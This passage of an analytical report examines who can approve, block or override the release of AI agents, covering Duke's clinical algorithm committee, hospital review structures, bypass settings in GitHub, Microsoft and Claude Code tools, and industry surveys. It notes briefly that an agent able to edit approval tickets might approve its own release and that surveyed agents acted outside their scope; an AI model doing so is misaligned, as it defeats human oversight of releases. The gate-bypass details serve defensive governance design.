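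The committee's power is also stated more clearly than in the company case studies. According to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*, the ABCDS group "reviews, approves, and manages" models intended for patient care, so it can presumably withhold approval. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of such frameworks, likens the checkpoints to regulatory stop points for software.

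Another review, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describes four phases for a new model. Developers first test it on past records. A silent evaluation follows, in which the model runs on current patients' data but does not influence their care. Companies could do the same with some agents, for example by having a refund agent make decisions that nobody carries out. Silent evaluation works less well for an agent that holds a conversation, because the customer's next message depends on the agent's last one.

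Duke also has a fast track. In May 2024 it drafted templates for this track that list the evidence a team might submit at each of three checkpoints. At the first, Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), a team that wants to use a bought model may submit the vendor's description of it and justify any decision thresholds set locally. The last, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), comes after the tool is in use and calls for a monitoring report on the tool's performance, its effect on care and how widely staff have adopted it.

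The release gate proper is Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), which a tool reaches before clinical use. The evidence includes:

- a test on a small, representative group of patients, for instance by comparing the tool's output with their charts
- an assessment of what false positives, false negatives and hallucinations could do
- a monitoring plan, with criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool
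- training materials and screenshots of the interface
- a record of changes to the tool's inputs, its thresholds or the actions it supports.

The committee may also require that an institutional review board, which oversees the ethics of research on people, approve a protocol before anyone uses the tool on patients. This would let the committee delay a release without refusing it.

The template is a good model for a deploying company, but it sets no pass mark, such as an error rate above which the committee must refuse, so the reviewers must decide case by case what is good enough. It starts with a brief executive summary and a recommendation on whether to proceed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a summary is soft information. The chart comparison is harder evidence, provided that the reviewers can open the same charts. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and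 fair development* describes a guide that Duke wrote to standardise its criteria and make reviews more objective, and illustrates it with four technologies that went through evaluation.

Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists fourteen people by name and job. The leaders of the regulatory subcommittee are a university lawyer, the head of regulatory affairs and the head of the health system's institutional review board. A biostatistician and a doctor who directs data science for women's health lead the evaluation subcommittee, and two doctors who specialise in medical informatics lead the implementation and monitoring subcommittee. The other members come from nursing, surgery and the medical school's innovation office. The committee has more relevant expertise than most companies could assemble, and it meets the bank regulators' condition of competence.

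The committee's independence is harder to judge. The list has two co-chairs, Michael Pencina, then vice dean for data science, and Eric Poon, the chief health information officer. Pencina is now chief AI scientist at the insurance and health-care company UnitedHealth Group, according to Duke University, and Duke Health referred to Poon as the committee's chair in early 2026. Poon's main job includes planning the information systems that doctors and nurses use. That gives him the standing to enforce a refusal, but he may also want some of the tools his committee reviews to succeed. A company would face the same trade-off if its chief information officer chaired its release reviews.

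Duke's published counts cover algorithms in use or under review, so they do not show how many the committee has refused. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) put the number under management at 52. By March 2026 it was more than 100, including tools that summarise notes, communicate with patients and streamline operations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The net increase is roughly one a month. Neither the committee's page nor the readiness template names anyone to whom a refused team could appeal.

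Duke has also tightened its controls on algorithms already in use. Healthcare Innovation reports that Duke is adding a flag to its patient safety reports so that staff can mark incidents involving an algorithm, and that it has opened an inbox for other problems. Clinicians who understand AI investigate some of these cases with the people responsible for the tool, but then "make their own determination". This keeps the conclusion separate from the people with a stake in it. That separation is less clear in the public description of the release gate. The public version of the rules may also be out of date, since Duke Health restricted a webinar on updates to ABCDS policy to its own faculty, staff and students.

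*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the institute was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Duke's registration rule would seem to cover such an agent, since a call to a triage nurse can affect a patient's care. But the pilot result measures the benefit to the sponsor. It would be the same if some of the diverted patients had needed a nurse at once, so a reviewer would also want to know how many did.

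The table sets Duke's arrangements beside those of the six companies.

| Organisation | Who brings a system in | Who reviews it | Who chairs or leads | Stated power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | Any department | Core team; council for high-risk cases | Chief privacy officer and chief AI and data officer | Advice on reducing risk |
| TELUS | Business teams, with help from data stewards | Data & Trust Office, with volunteer testers | Not named | Tools wait until "proven safe", but no one is named to decide |
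| BCG | Project teams | Specialists; council for high-risk cases | Chief AI ethics officer, with the council | Compulsory safeguards |
| Kroll | Not described | Working group that includes product and sales staff | Not named | Not described |
| IBM | Business units, with help from compliance specialists | Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology | Not named | Board decides on AI ethics policies and practices |
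| Randstad | Not described | Working group; steering committee for cross-border uses | Not named | Committee makes key decisions on AI use |
| Duke Health | The team that wants to use the algorithm | ABCDS committee and three subcommittees | Chief health information officer | Committee approves algorithms |

### When hospital leaders want a tool anyway

Other hospital systems have given their reviewers less power than Duke's appears to have. *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024) draws on a working group of six American health systems and on interviews with others. Economou directs Duke's programme and Duke AI Health paid for the work, so it is partly an insiders' account, but it covers practices that differ from Duke's.

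Parker and colleagues found three arrangements for deciding whether to use or retire a tool. In some organizations, the person who allocated the tool's budget decided, using the review as guidance. In others, the review team or a larger governance group decided. In the rest, executives made some or all of the decisions based on the reviewers' recommendations. Some review groups could veto a tool, while others could only raise concerns and suggest ways to reduce risk. Letting the budget holder decide often gives the decision to the tool's sponsor, since whoever pays for a tool usually wants to use it.

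The paper also describes an option for decision-makers who still consider a tool a high priority after a review group recommends against it because of specific risks. They can ask the group to work with the tool's developer or internal owner to reduce those risks. This is the closest thing to an override in any of these accounts, though the paper presents it only as a possibility and gives no actual case. One advantage is that the people who found the problem help to fix it. But the procedure also makes the reviewers contribute to a release they opposed, and they may find it awkward to object again once they have helped design the safeguards. A company that used this procedure could ask a different reviewer to judge the result.

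A review body's purpose can also affect how readily it refuses a tool. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes the structure at University of Wisconsin Health and argues that governance matters for patient safety and accountability, and also because it builds clinicians' trust and so improves adoption. A gate that doctors trust probably does make good tools spread faster. But if senior managers judge a committee by how many tools clinicians adopt, each refusal will count against it.

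### Committees, embedded reviewers and risk tiers

A central committee such as Duke's applies the same criteria to every team and sees all the AI systems an organisation uses. Its members can come from outside the sponsor's department, and their seniority can make a refusal hard to ignore. Parker and colleagues found that smaller health systems, and those with less AI expertise, generally preferred central review because it lets them make the most of the few experts they have. Very large health systems varied, and some reviewed tools centrally but left the final decision to each region or site. This keeps the expertise together but gives the power to block a tool to people closer to its sponsors.

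The main objection to a committee is delay. A committee that meets monthly and considers four agents each time can review 48 a year. If a company submitted 100 in a year, 52 would still be waiting at the end of it, and a team joining the queue then would wait about thirteen months. The consultancy Bain adds that companies often consult risk staff only at the end, when they know little about the product and have no reason to help it succeed, so they keep asking questions or reject it to be safe.

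Reviewers placed inside product teams have information that a committee lacks, because they see raw failures as engineers find them. They can also ask for changes while these are still easy to make. Bain reports that an unnamed bank had fewer handoffs and faster delivery after it put risk specialists in its product squads, and it attributes the improvement to that change. Similarly, IBM has compliance specialists who help its business units manage assessments and controls. TELUS's data stewards also work inside the business, but they are closer to advisers than reviewers, because executives appoint them from the business's own data leaders and they help teams submit assessments.

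An embedded reviewer risks being captured, which means coming to share the team's interests. A specialist who sits with a squad every day wants to be a good colleague, and may owe a pay rise to the manager whose launch is at stake. We can't tell from Bain's results whether this happened at the bank, because a captured reviewer would also make delivery faster. Bain treats independence partly as an obstacle, noting that some risk staff think their role requires "independence and objectivity" and see themselves as protectors instead of advisers. American bank regulators ask for much the same qualities in people who check models. An embedded specialist could keep more of that independence if the risk department set the specialist's pay and someone outside the squad had the power to block launches. The specialist would then give that person evidence and would not have to refuse a colleague's launch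 alone.

Tiered review sends riskier systems to a committee and gives the rest a light check, which reduces the temptation to bypass review. Mastercard and BCG both reserve their councils for high-risk cases. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, propose a hospital framework developed largely by staff of Advocate Health and Wake Forest University. Kramer (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible Ethical and Equitable AI at a Large Multi-State Health System*, says that people consulted on the framework's design wanted tiers such as low, medium, high and intolerable risk, with quicker review for low-risk tools. An "intolerable" tier implies that reviewers should refuse some systems whatever their benefits.

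A tiered gate depends on correct classification, but the sponsor gains from a low rating, as with the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Bain suggests training product managers to spot heightened risks and send those cases for formal review. This saves the risk department time but lets product managers decide which cases reviewers see. At Mastercard the core governance team does the screening, which is safer, although the team still relies on what departments tell it.

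If a team argues for a low rating because a person checks everything the system produces, as is common, it should have to show how often the checkers catch mistakes. Bain proposes matching controls to three levels of autonomy: AI as an assistant, AI that acts with a person in the loop, and AI that acts alone. An agent that drafts replies to patients for a doctor to send would fall below the top level. But Healthcare Innovation reports that Raj Ratwani of the hospital group MedStar Health cited simulation studies in which 75% of physicians failed to catch an error in such a draft.

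Ratings also go out of date as agents and vendors' software change. Parker and colleagues note that health systems struggle to notice when a vendor adds AI to software they already use, or significantly updates a tool they have already approved. Duke asks for a record of changed inputs, thresholds and actions, which partly addresses this problem, and a company could add new tools and permissions to that record.

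Random checks would catch some of the wrong ratings. Suppose that a company releases 100 agents a year, that teams rate 80 of them low-risk, and that four of those 80 belong in a higher tier. If the monthly committee can review 48 agents a year and must review the other 20, it has room for 28 more. Re-examining ten randomly chosen low-risk agents would give it about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the four. Re-examining 28 would raise the chance to about 83%. Some of these agents would already be live, so the committee would need the power to suspend agents as well as block releases.

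## What deployment software lets people approve, block and bypass

A committee's refusal to release an agent does not itself block the release. Someone usually puts an agent into use by clicking a button, and the software's settings determine whose account can click it. A person with administrator rights can often release the agent whatever the company's policy. Product documentation is good evidence of who is able to release an agent, because it describes the permissions and defaults precisely and anyone can check them. It does not show how a given company has configured the product or how often its staff use a bypass. An internal auditor could find out much of this from the settings page and the logs.

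### One release on GitHub

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned service that programmers use to store code and many companies use to release it. The code for a product sits in a repository, a shared folder that keeps every earlier version. Suppose the retailer in the refund example keeps its agent's code and prompt in one, and an engineer rewrites the sentence in the prompt that defines when a refund is due. Saving the change starts a workflow, a series of automatic steps. The first steps run the test conversations, and the last copies the new version to production, the servers that real customers use.

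The retailer can register production as an "environment" and attach conditions to it. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes several, including a waiting period of up to 30 days, but the one closest to a release gate is the required reviewer. The workflow pauses before the last step, and a reviewer approves or rejects the request and may add a comment. The workflow cannot read the passwords stored with the environment until someone approves, so if it needs them to reach production, it cannot deploy without approval.

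The retailer can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one of them has to approve. If it lists security, legal and the product team, the product team's approval alone is enough. A team that knows its reviewers can ask the most lenient one. If each of six reviewers independently had a 20% chance of approving a weak agent, the chance that at least one would approve it would be about 74%. To require approval from both security and legal, the retailer needs two checkpoints in a row, or an outside approval system connected through a custom rule, a feature GitHub still labels a preview.

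According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a rejection also makes only that run of the workflow fail. A later run produces a new request, which any listed reviewer may approve, so the release stays blocked only as long as the other reviewers respect the rejection.

On GitHub, people can approve their own changes unless someone has turned on a setting that prevents it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) explains that before this setting was introduced in October 2023, a required reviewer who started a release could also approve it. The setting ensures that a second person approves the release, but that person may be a close colleague who answers to the same sponsor.

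By default, administrators can skip all of these rules. GitHub introduced this bypass in March 2023 and called it "break glass" (GitHub, 2023). The administrator selects the environment, gives a reason in a comment box and clicks a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying". This is a full override, and the comment may be its only written explanation. The comment need not include the details that belong in a risk acceptance.

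There is a good reason to keep the bypass. If the refund agent starts paying everyone at three in the morning, the fix has to go out while the reviewers are asleep. A company can switch the bypass off, but according to GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment*, only people with administrator access to the repository can change that setting, and they are the people it restrains. Switching it off is still worthwhile, because an administrator would then have to change the gate's settings to get around it, which is harder to pass off as routine.

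A new GitHub environment normally has no protection rules until an administrator adds them. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only for public repositories. A small company on the Team plan that keeps its code private, as most companies do, therefore cannot use this feature to hold an agent's release until a reviewer approves it, even if company policy requires that approval.

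Independent reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a lawyer or risk officer can hold a release without being able to change the code.

### Agents that office staff build themselves

Many agents never pass through a programmer's workflow. Microsoft sells two tools that let ordinary staff build them. With Agent Builder, part of the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, an employee describes an agent in plain language. With Copilot Studio, staff can build more capable agents and connect them to more places, including public websites. IT administrators oversee both tools from the Microsoft 365 admin centre and other consoles.

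A new agent in Microsoft's Agent Builder is private until its maker shares it with named colleagues or through a link that works for everyone in the company. All users can share agents unless an administrator restricts sharing. Microsoft's table of distribution methods lists the review for a shared agent as "None", and the maker's later changes reach colleagues immediately. Administrators can see shared agents and block any they consider unsafe, but people may already be using an agent by then. If an administrator tightens the sharing rules, agents already shared remain available.

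An agent's maker needs approval to list it in the company's own section of the Agent Store, where any employee could find it. Only people with the AI Administrator or Global Administrator role can approve such a request, so a chief risk officer without either role cannot. Microsoft notes that others with access to the admin centre can monitor the request but cannot act on it.

An administrator who does get to review an agent sees its name and description, its data sources, the permissions it requests and the actions it can take. Microsoft does not list test results for review. An administrator could learn from this screen that the refund agent can issue refunds, but not that it wrongly issued nine in 1,000 tests. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the administrator would have formal authority and the maker real authority.

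Requests can also go unseen. Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026), a practitioner's walkthrough, reports that administrators get no notification when someone submits an agent, so a company needs another way to tell them. A later Microsoft notice gives a rare hint of how companies use the queue. It announced a one-time removal of requests pending since before June 1, 2026, and gave administrators until August 20 to approve or reject any they wanted to keep, by which time those requests would have waited more than eleven weeks. Microsoft didn't give the number of requests, but evidently thought there were enough to clear out.

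In Copilot Studio, an agent's owner and anyone with Editor permission can publish it. Publishing updates the agent everywhere it is connected, which can include Teams, Slack, Facebook and the company's website. Listing an agent for all staff in the Teams store requires an administrator's approval, but the documented steps for adding one to a website include no approval. Microsoft sign-in is on by default. If the maker turns it off, anyone with the link can talk to the agent, although the agent then cannot use tools that depend on the user's own credentials. According to Microsoft, administrators' limits on sharing apply only to agents that require sign-in. Unless the company has prevented this with other policies, as Microsoft recommends, an employee may be able to release an agent to customers without the approval needed to list it for all staff.

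An approved agent may later change without a new approval. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft requires a new approval when the maker changes details such as the icon or description, but lets the maker publish "content updates" as often as desired. Rewritten instructions would seem to count as content updates, and so reach users without going back to the administrator. For Agent Builder, by contrast, Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* states that every update to a store agent starts a new review.

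The admin centre's guidance seems to conflict with the Copilot Studio rule, because it says that updates wait for approval while users keep the previous version. Perhaps this applies only to updates that makers have to resubmit. A company could check this by changing a harmless approved agent and seeing whether the change reaches users without new approval. Microsoft says that a team using Foundry, its platform for professional developers, can move a published agent to a new version without needing "to republish" it to Teams.

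### The same gate in two places

Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, can release software as well as write it. When engineers use it for releases, the company needs a check that the agent cannot pass on its own. Anthropic recommends a "hook", a short program that runs before Claude Code takes an action and can allow the action, block it, or prompt the person at the keyboard for approval.

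Anthropic's example is an insurer's customer portal with three copies. Claude Code may release freely to the developers' copy but generally has to ask the engineer before releasing to the rehearsal copy. For production, the hook looks up a change ticket (a record in the company's approval system) and blocks the release unless the release manager has approved that exact version. Changing a single sentence would therefore require a new approval, unlike a content update in Copilot Studio. The example is also set to block the release if the hook fails to start.

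How hard this gate is to bypass depends on where the company stores it. An engineer can switch off a hook in the project's settings, which sit beside the code, because Anthropic gives an engineer's local settings priority over the project's. A hook in managed settings, which the company's administrators distribute to every machine, takes priority over both, so an engineer can't switch it off locally. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* makes an exception only for some security settings, where a stricter value from a lower level still counts. A hook in the project's settings still prevents accidents, and teams can adjust it without waiting for a central department.

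Managed settings move the power to override higher up in the company. Anthropic says that when a company distributes them through Anthropic's console, an Owner or Primary Owner of its account can still change them. The company also has to protect the machines and the approval records. Anthropic advises it to deliver the settings through software that manages employees' devices, have the production server check the ticket as well, and make sure the agent cannot write to the ticket system. An agent that could edit tickets might approve its own release.

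Kovrr suggested asking whether a gate has ever refused anything, but logs may not show every refusal. Anthropic notes that versions of Claude Code from before mid-November 2026 left no record when a managed hook refused a direct call to a tool. A company that relied on those logs could wrongly conclude that a strict gate had never stopped a release.

### When written and technical authority differ

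The table sorts these settings by the four powers over a release. The power to run tests falls mostly outside the approval screens.

| Gate | Sets the conditions | Runs the tests | Can block | Can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub environment | Repository administrators | Engineers, through the workflow | Any required reviewer, one run at a time | Repository administrators, by default |
| Microsoft Agent Store listing | AI and Global Administrators | The agent's maker | AI and Global Administrators | The same administrators |
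| Agent Builder agent shared by link | The maker, within any sharing limits | The maker | Nobody beforehand; administrators afterwards | No block to override |
| Claude Code hook in managed settings | Company leaders list the approvals and a platform engineer writes the hook | Engineers, outside the hook | The release manager, by withholding approval | Whoever controls the managed settings |
| Claude Code hook in project settings | The project team | Engineers, outside the hook | The release manager, while the hook is on | An engineer on the project |

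Suppose the retailer's policy gives its AI committee a veto, but nobody has listed a committee member as a required reviewer on GitHub, so GitHub does not enforce the veto. On Tuesday the committee votes to block the refund agent. On Wednesday the head of the product team, a listed reviewer, approves the release, and GitHub records it as properly reviewed. Most managers would not defy a committee so openly, but some would think that the vote applied to an earlier version or that the latest fix had answered the objection. The committee might not hear of the release for weeks.

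The retailer could fix this by making the committee's delegate the only required reviewer, preventing self-review and switching off the bypass. It should also take administrator rights over the repository away from the sponsor's department. The delegate would need a deputy, or releases would stop whenever the delegate was on holiday.

The opposite mismatch arises when a platform team, the engineers or IT staff who run shared systems, can block a release but has no mandate to do so. Suppose an administrator at the retailer receives a request to list a new agent in the Agent Store. She can block it by rejecting the request or not acting on it, but the policy does not mention her, and nobody has told her what failure rate is acceptable. If she rejects the agent as unsafe, the sponsor can question whether that is the IT department's decision, and her manager will probably tell her to approve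 it. If she approves it after checking only the name and the data sources, colleagues may later assume that she reviewed its safety.

One remedy, modelled on the insurer's hook, is for the policy to require her to publish an agent only when the reviewer has signed a decision for that version, and to reject everything else. She would not need to become an expert on agents, because she would be enforcing the reviewer's judgement, and she would have a written rule to show the sponsor.

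## What surveys report about who decides and whether agents are checked

Software settings may contradict written policies at only a few companies or at most of them. Only surveys cover enough companies to tell, and many have appeared since 2024, mostly from firms that sell AI software, security or advice. They show fairly well which executives companies put in charge of AI and how much staff trust their own controls. They show much less about release gates, because the sponsors hardly ever asked whether a reviewer can stop an agent or what happens when a reviewer tries.

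### Who decides

IAPP ran the earliest of these surveys in spring 2024, with more than 670 respondents from 45 countries and territories. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, half of AI governance professionals typically work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and there is "no clear best practice" for organising them. Working in one of those departments puts a reviewer outside the product team but doesn't give them power over a release. Asked what made AI governance difficult, 35% of respondents chose its lack of representation at senior levels. More than 40% said that the absence of a clear mandate made AI governance hard to report on. Because IAPP focuses on privacy, its survey probably overstates how much of the work falls to privacy and legal staff.

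Later surveys asked about particular executives' roles, mostly in spending decisions. The research firm Verdantix surveyed 306 senior leaders responsible for their companies' AI strategies. Its report, *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (August 2026), found that the chief executive makes the final decision on "major AI investments" at 40% of organisations, and the chief information officer (CIO) or head of IT does at 23%. About 48% of respondents had a chief AI officer, but only 4% said that this officer made the final decision. The chief AI officer therefore makes the final decision at most at about one in twelve of the companies that have one.

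BCG got a higher figure for chief executives by asking them about their own role. Its AI Radar survey for 2026 covered nearly 2,400 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. Nearly three quarters of the chief executives called themselves their organisation's "main decision maker on AI", twice the share of the year before. That phrase is looser than "final decision-maker", and it is flattering to the person answering. Half of the chief executives also believed they could lose their job if AI did not pay off. A reviewer who appeals to the chief executive over a disputed agent may therefore be appealing to someone who, like the agent's sponsor, has a motive to release it.

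*The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (Schellman, August 20, 2026) reports a much smaller role for the chief executive than Verdantix does. Schellman, which audits companies' security and AI controls, asked about "AI purchasing and adoption decisions". The CIO or head of IT had authority over these decisions at 42% of organisations, a chief data or AI officer at 16%, and the chief executive at 10%. Schellman's summary does not state how many organisations answered. Chief executives may approve the budget and leave the choice of tools to IT, which would explain the difference from Verdantix's result, but the samples may also differ.

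Schellman adds that in most of these organisations the executive who chooses an AI tool is also accountable for any harm it does. It considers this a weakness because that person has an incentive to see the tool as low-risk. Kovrr, by contrast, wanted the same person to decide on an agent and be accountable for it. The two views are compatible if one executive decides and somebody else assesses the risk. Schellman is an auditor and has a commercial interest in second opinions, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

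Authority to invest in AI agents is different from authority to release them. If the retailer's chief executive approves $2 million for customer-service agents in January, that does not settle who decides in June whether nine wrongful refunds in 1,000 tests are acceptable. One investment can also pay for dozens of agents, each of which changes many times. A chief executive could truthfully tell Verdantix that she makes the final decision on AI investments even if she has never approved a release.

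Only one of these surveys asked who approves agents for production. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, conducted it for the security company Cequence. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the sample was 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that CIOs and chief technology officers (CTOs) approve 54.5% of agent deployments, while security chiefs have that authority in 15.8% of organisations. The survey is the likely source of a ranking, repeated in many articles, that places security chiefs well behind CIOs and CTOs.

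The first percentage in SecureWorld's sentence refers to deployments and the second to organisations. Both correspond to whole numbers of respondents, 110 and 32 out of 202, so they are most likely the shares who chose each answer. The other 60 respondents, or 30%, would then have chosen other answers. An AI committee or a risk officer named in those answers could be an independent reviewer, but a product manager would be a sponsor approving her own launch. A breakdown of that 30% would be more useful than the headline for determining who controls a release gate.

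The choice of respondents may also have influenced the ranking. TechInformed reports that 91% of EMA's respondents worked in technology functions and 71% at organisations with headquarters in North America. Technology staff may know best the approvals that go through their own department, and may overlook an agent that the marketing team launched without them. Chance alone would not reverse the order, because the margin of error on the 54.5% would be only about seven points if the 202 respondents were a random sample.

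An older ranking looks similar and is easy to cite by mistake, but it covers who owns AI security, which means protecting the systems. In 2025 the security firm Acuvity surveyed 275 executives in security, IT, risk, compliance and data, and reported the owners as CIOs (29%), chief data officers (17%), infrastructure teams (15%) and security chiefs (14.5%). Press coverage included The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders*, and Proofpoint (2025) gives the same 29% in a report on its website. A CIO could own AI security and still have no say over whether the customer-service department launches a refund agent.

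Security chiefs describe their own position as much stronger. Splunk's *The CISO Report* surveyed 650 of them, and 96% said that they oversee AI governance and risk across the company. "Oversee" could mean anything from holding a veto to only receiving updates.

| Survey | Who answered | Decision or duty | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdantix, 2026 | 306 leaders of AI strategy | Final decision on major AI investments | Chief executive, 40% |
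| BCG, 2026 | 640 chief executives | Main decision maker on AI | Themselves, nearly three quarters |
| Schellman, 2026 | Organisations, number not stated | Purchasing and adoption | CIO or head of IT, 42% |
| EMA for Cequence, 2026, in SecureWorld | 202 IT and security leaders | Approving agents for production | CIO or CTO, 54.5% |
| Acuvity, 2025 | 275 executives, largely in IT, security and risk | Owning AI security | CIO, 29% |
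| Splunk | 650 security chiefs | Overseeing AI governance and risk | Themselves, 96% |

Chief executives mostly named themselves, technology staff mostly named technology chiefs, and nearly all the security chiefs said they oversee AI. These answers could all be right, since they concern different decisions and several people can share one. But a survey of only one group cannot show who prevails when that group disagrees with another.

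Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) bears more directly on such disputes. Okta, which sells software that controls who can access what, surveyed 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives, finishing in June 2026. Only 31% felt fully aligned with their top executives and board on how much AI risk is acceptable. A security chief who tolerates less risk than the board will sometimes want to block an agent that the board would release, and in most companies the board's view will win. Okta reports a figure of 12% for the United States, but that represents only about five of roughly 43 American respondents (14.1% of the sample).

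About 20% of organisations in Okta's survey leave the management of agents to the team that deployed them, case by case. This figure is about agents' access to systems, not the decision to launch them, but a company that lets the deploying team decide what its own agent can access probably doesn't have a strict independent reviewer for releases.

### Whether anyone checks the agents

Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 3,900 employees, including 1,500 IT professionals, in February and March 2026. All worked at organisations with at least 500 employees, across six countries. Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) reports that 65% of IT organisations have "AI risk review processes", 59% have policies for evaluating or approving new AI solutions, and 49% have oversight bodies.

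*Organizations face a major AI governance gap*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, restates the 65% as the share of organisations that "perform pre-deployment AI risk reviews", but Ivanti's wording doesn't mention deployment. A company that reviews all its AI tools once a year, long after launch, could answer yes, so the share with a release gate may be much lower than 65%.

Ivanti also reports its survey's figure for owners in two ways. In the full report, 85% of IT professionals claimed a "named, accountable owner for every AI agent and workflow", while only 42% said that accountability was actually clear. Ivanti's infographic, *5 Things Every Leader Needs to Know About AI Accountability*, has the same version. But Ivanti's press release (2026) describes the 85% as having "AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place". These are different claims, since a retailer could have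 an AI policy but no owner for its refund agent. The full report is probably the better guide, because the infographic and press release only summarise it.

If the full report is right, the gap between 85% and 42% is easy to explain, because a company can name an owner in one line of a spreadsheet without deciding which of the four powers over a release the owner holds.

Ivanti also found that, in companies with AI policies, only 24% of employees said staff follow them "very consistently", meaning almost all the time. This is good evidence of a gap between policy and practice, but weak evidence about release gates, because employees could have been thinking of other rules in such policies, such as whether staff may paste customer data into a chatbot.

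In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, published in January 2026, 21% said they had a "mature" governance model for agents. All the respondents were directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on which decisions an agent can make alone, real-time monitoring, and records of the agent's actions. These all operate after launch, so the 21% can't be used to estimate how many companies have a working release check. A bank with a strict release committee but no real-time monitoring could fairly answer no, and a company that monitors everything could answer yes even if it lets sponsors launch whatever they like.

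Respondents give much less positive answers to more specific questions. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. SecureWorld reports that in EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the access their task required.

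Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, told SecureWorld that such confidence usually reflects compliance, because people complete a workflow, agree to a list of rules, and assume they are secure. His employer sells the technical controls he says are missing, but the pattern also appears in surveys with other sponsors. If "risk review processes" is like the other broad phrases, far fewer than 65% of companies would say yes to a question such as "Did someone outside the product team test your last agent before it went live?"

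### Gravitee's 14.4%

The most quoted figure about approval is 14.4%, for agents going live with full security or IT approval. It comes from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the research company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives for Gravitee in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, at banks and companies with at least 250 employees.

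Writers disagree about what the 14.4% is a share of. Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, treats it as a share of agents and concludes that more than eight in ten run without full approval. *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* describes it as the share of organisations that send agents into production with full approval. The news site DIGIT reports that "barely 14%" of development teams have full security approval for their new agents.

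It makes a large difference whether the 14.4% refers to agents or to companies that approve every agent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies with ten agents each, the first reading means that 1,440 of the 10,000 agents have full approval. The second means that 144 companies account for 1,440 approved agents, and the other 856 may have approved some of theirs. If those 856 approved half, that would add 4,280 agents, and 57% of all agents would have full approval.

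It is safer to read Gravitee's full-approval figure as a share of respondents. Two of the three accounts treat it that way, and an executive can answer such a question more easily than estimate a fraction of all the company's agents. If that reading is right, the claim that 85.6% of agents lack full approval is wrong, and the true figure could be less than half of that. It is also unclear who answered, since nocode.tech (2026) gives 919 respondents for the same report, which may combine more than one sample.

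Sources report another Gravitee figure in opposite ways. Gravitee's press release says 47% of agents are not monitored or secured, which it estimates at more than 1.5 million of the 3 million agents at large firms. DIGIT reports that organisations monitor or secure an average of 47% of their agents, leaving more than half without oversight. DIGIT's version fits Gravitee's estimate better, because 53% of 3 million is 1.59 million and 47% is 1.41 million. Unless there were well over 3 million agents, the press release probably has the percentage backwards.

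Gravitee reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident in the previous twelve months. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* attributes a figure of 54% to the same Gravitee report, made up of 18% with confirmed incidents and 36% with near misses. Because both figures are attributed to the same report, the difference is not evidence of a fall from one edition to the next.

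The 54% figure comes from a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, not from a second edition of Gravitee's survey. VentureBeat reported those three percentages as its own findings. *54% of Enterprises Have Had an AI Agent Incident* (Anaya, 2026) also credits VentureBeat and puts the sample at 107 companies. No-Code IRL and nocode.tech are the same website, so it has published both 88% and 54% as Gravitee's result.

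The mix-up may have begun with an earlier VentureBeat article. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reproduces a passage that describes a VentureBeat survey of 108 companies and, in the next sentence, Gravitee's survey. A quick reader could assign the numbers to the wrong survey. *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* lists the 88% in a table of findings by Akeyless, another security vendor.

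The two incident figures also measure different things. Gravitee's includes suspected incidents, which may not have happened. VentureBeat's includes near misses that staff caught before any harm, which are partly evidence that controls work. Counting only confirmed incidents lowers VentureBeat's figure to 18%, or about 19 companies. In EMA's survey, 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, but only 29% reported a measurable effect such as exposed data or lost money. Estimates of the share of companies with an agent incident can therefore range from 18% to 88%, depending on the definition and the sample. None of these figures shows whether the agents had passed a release check.

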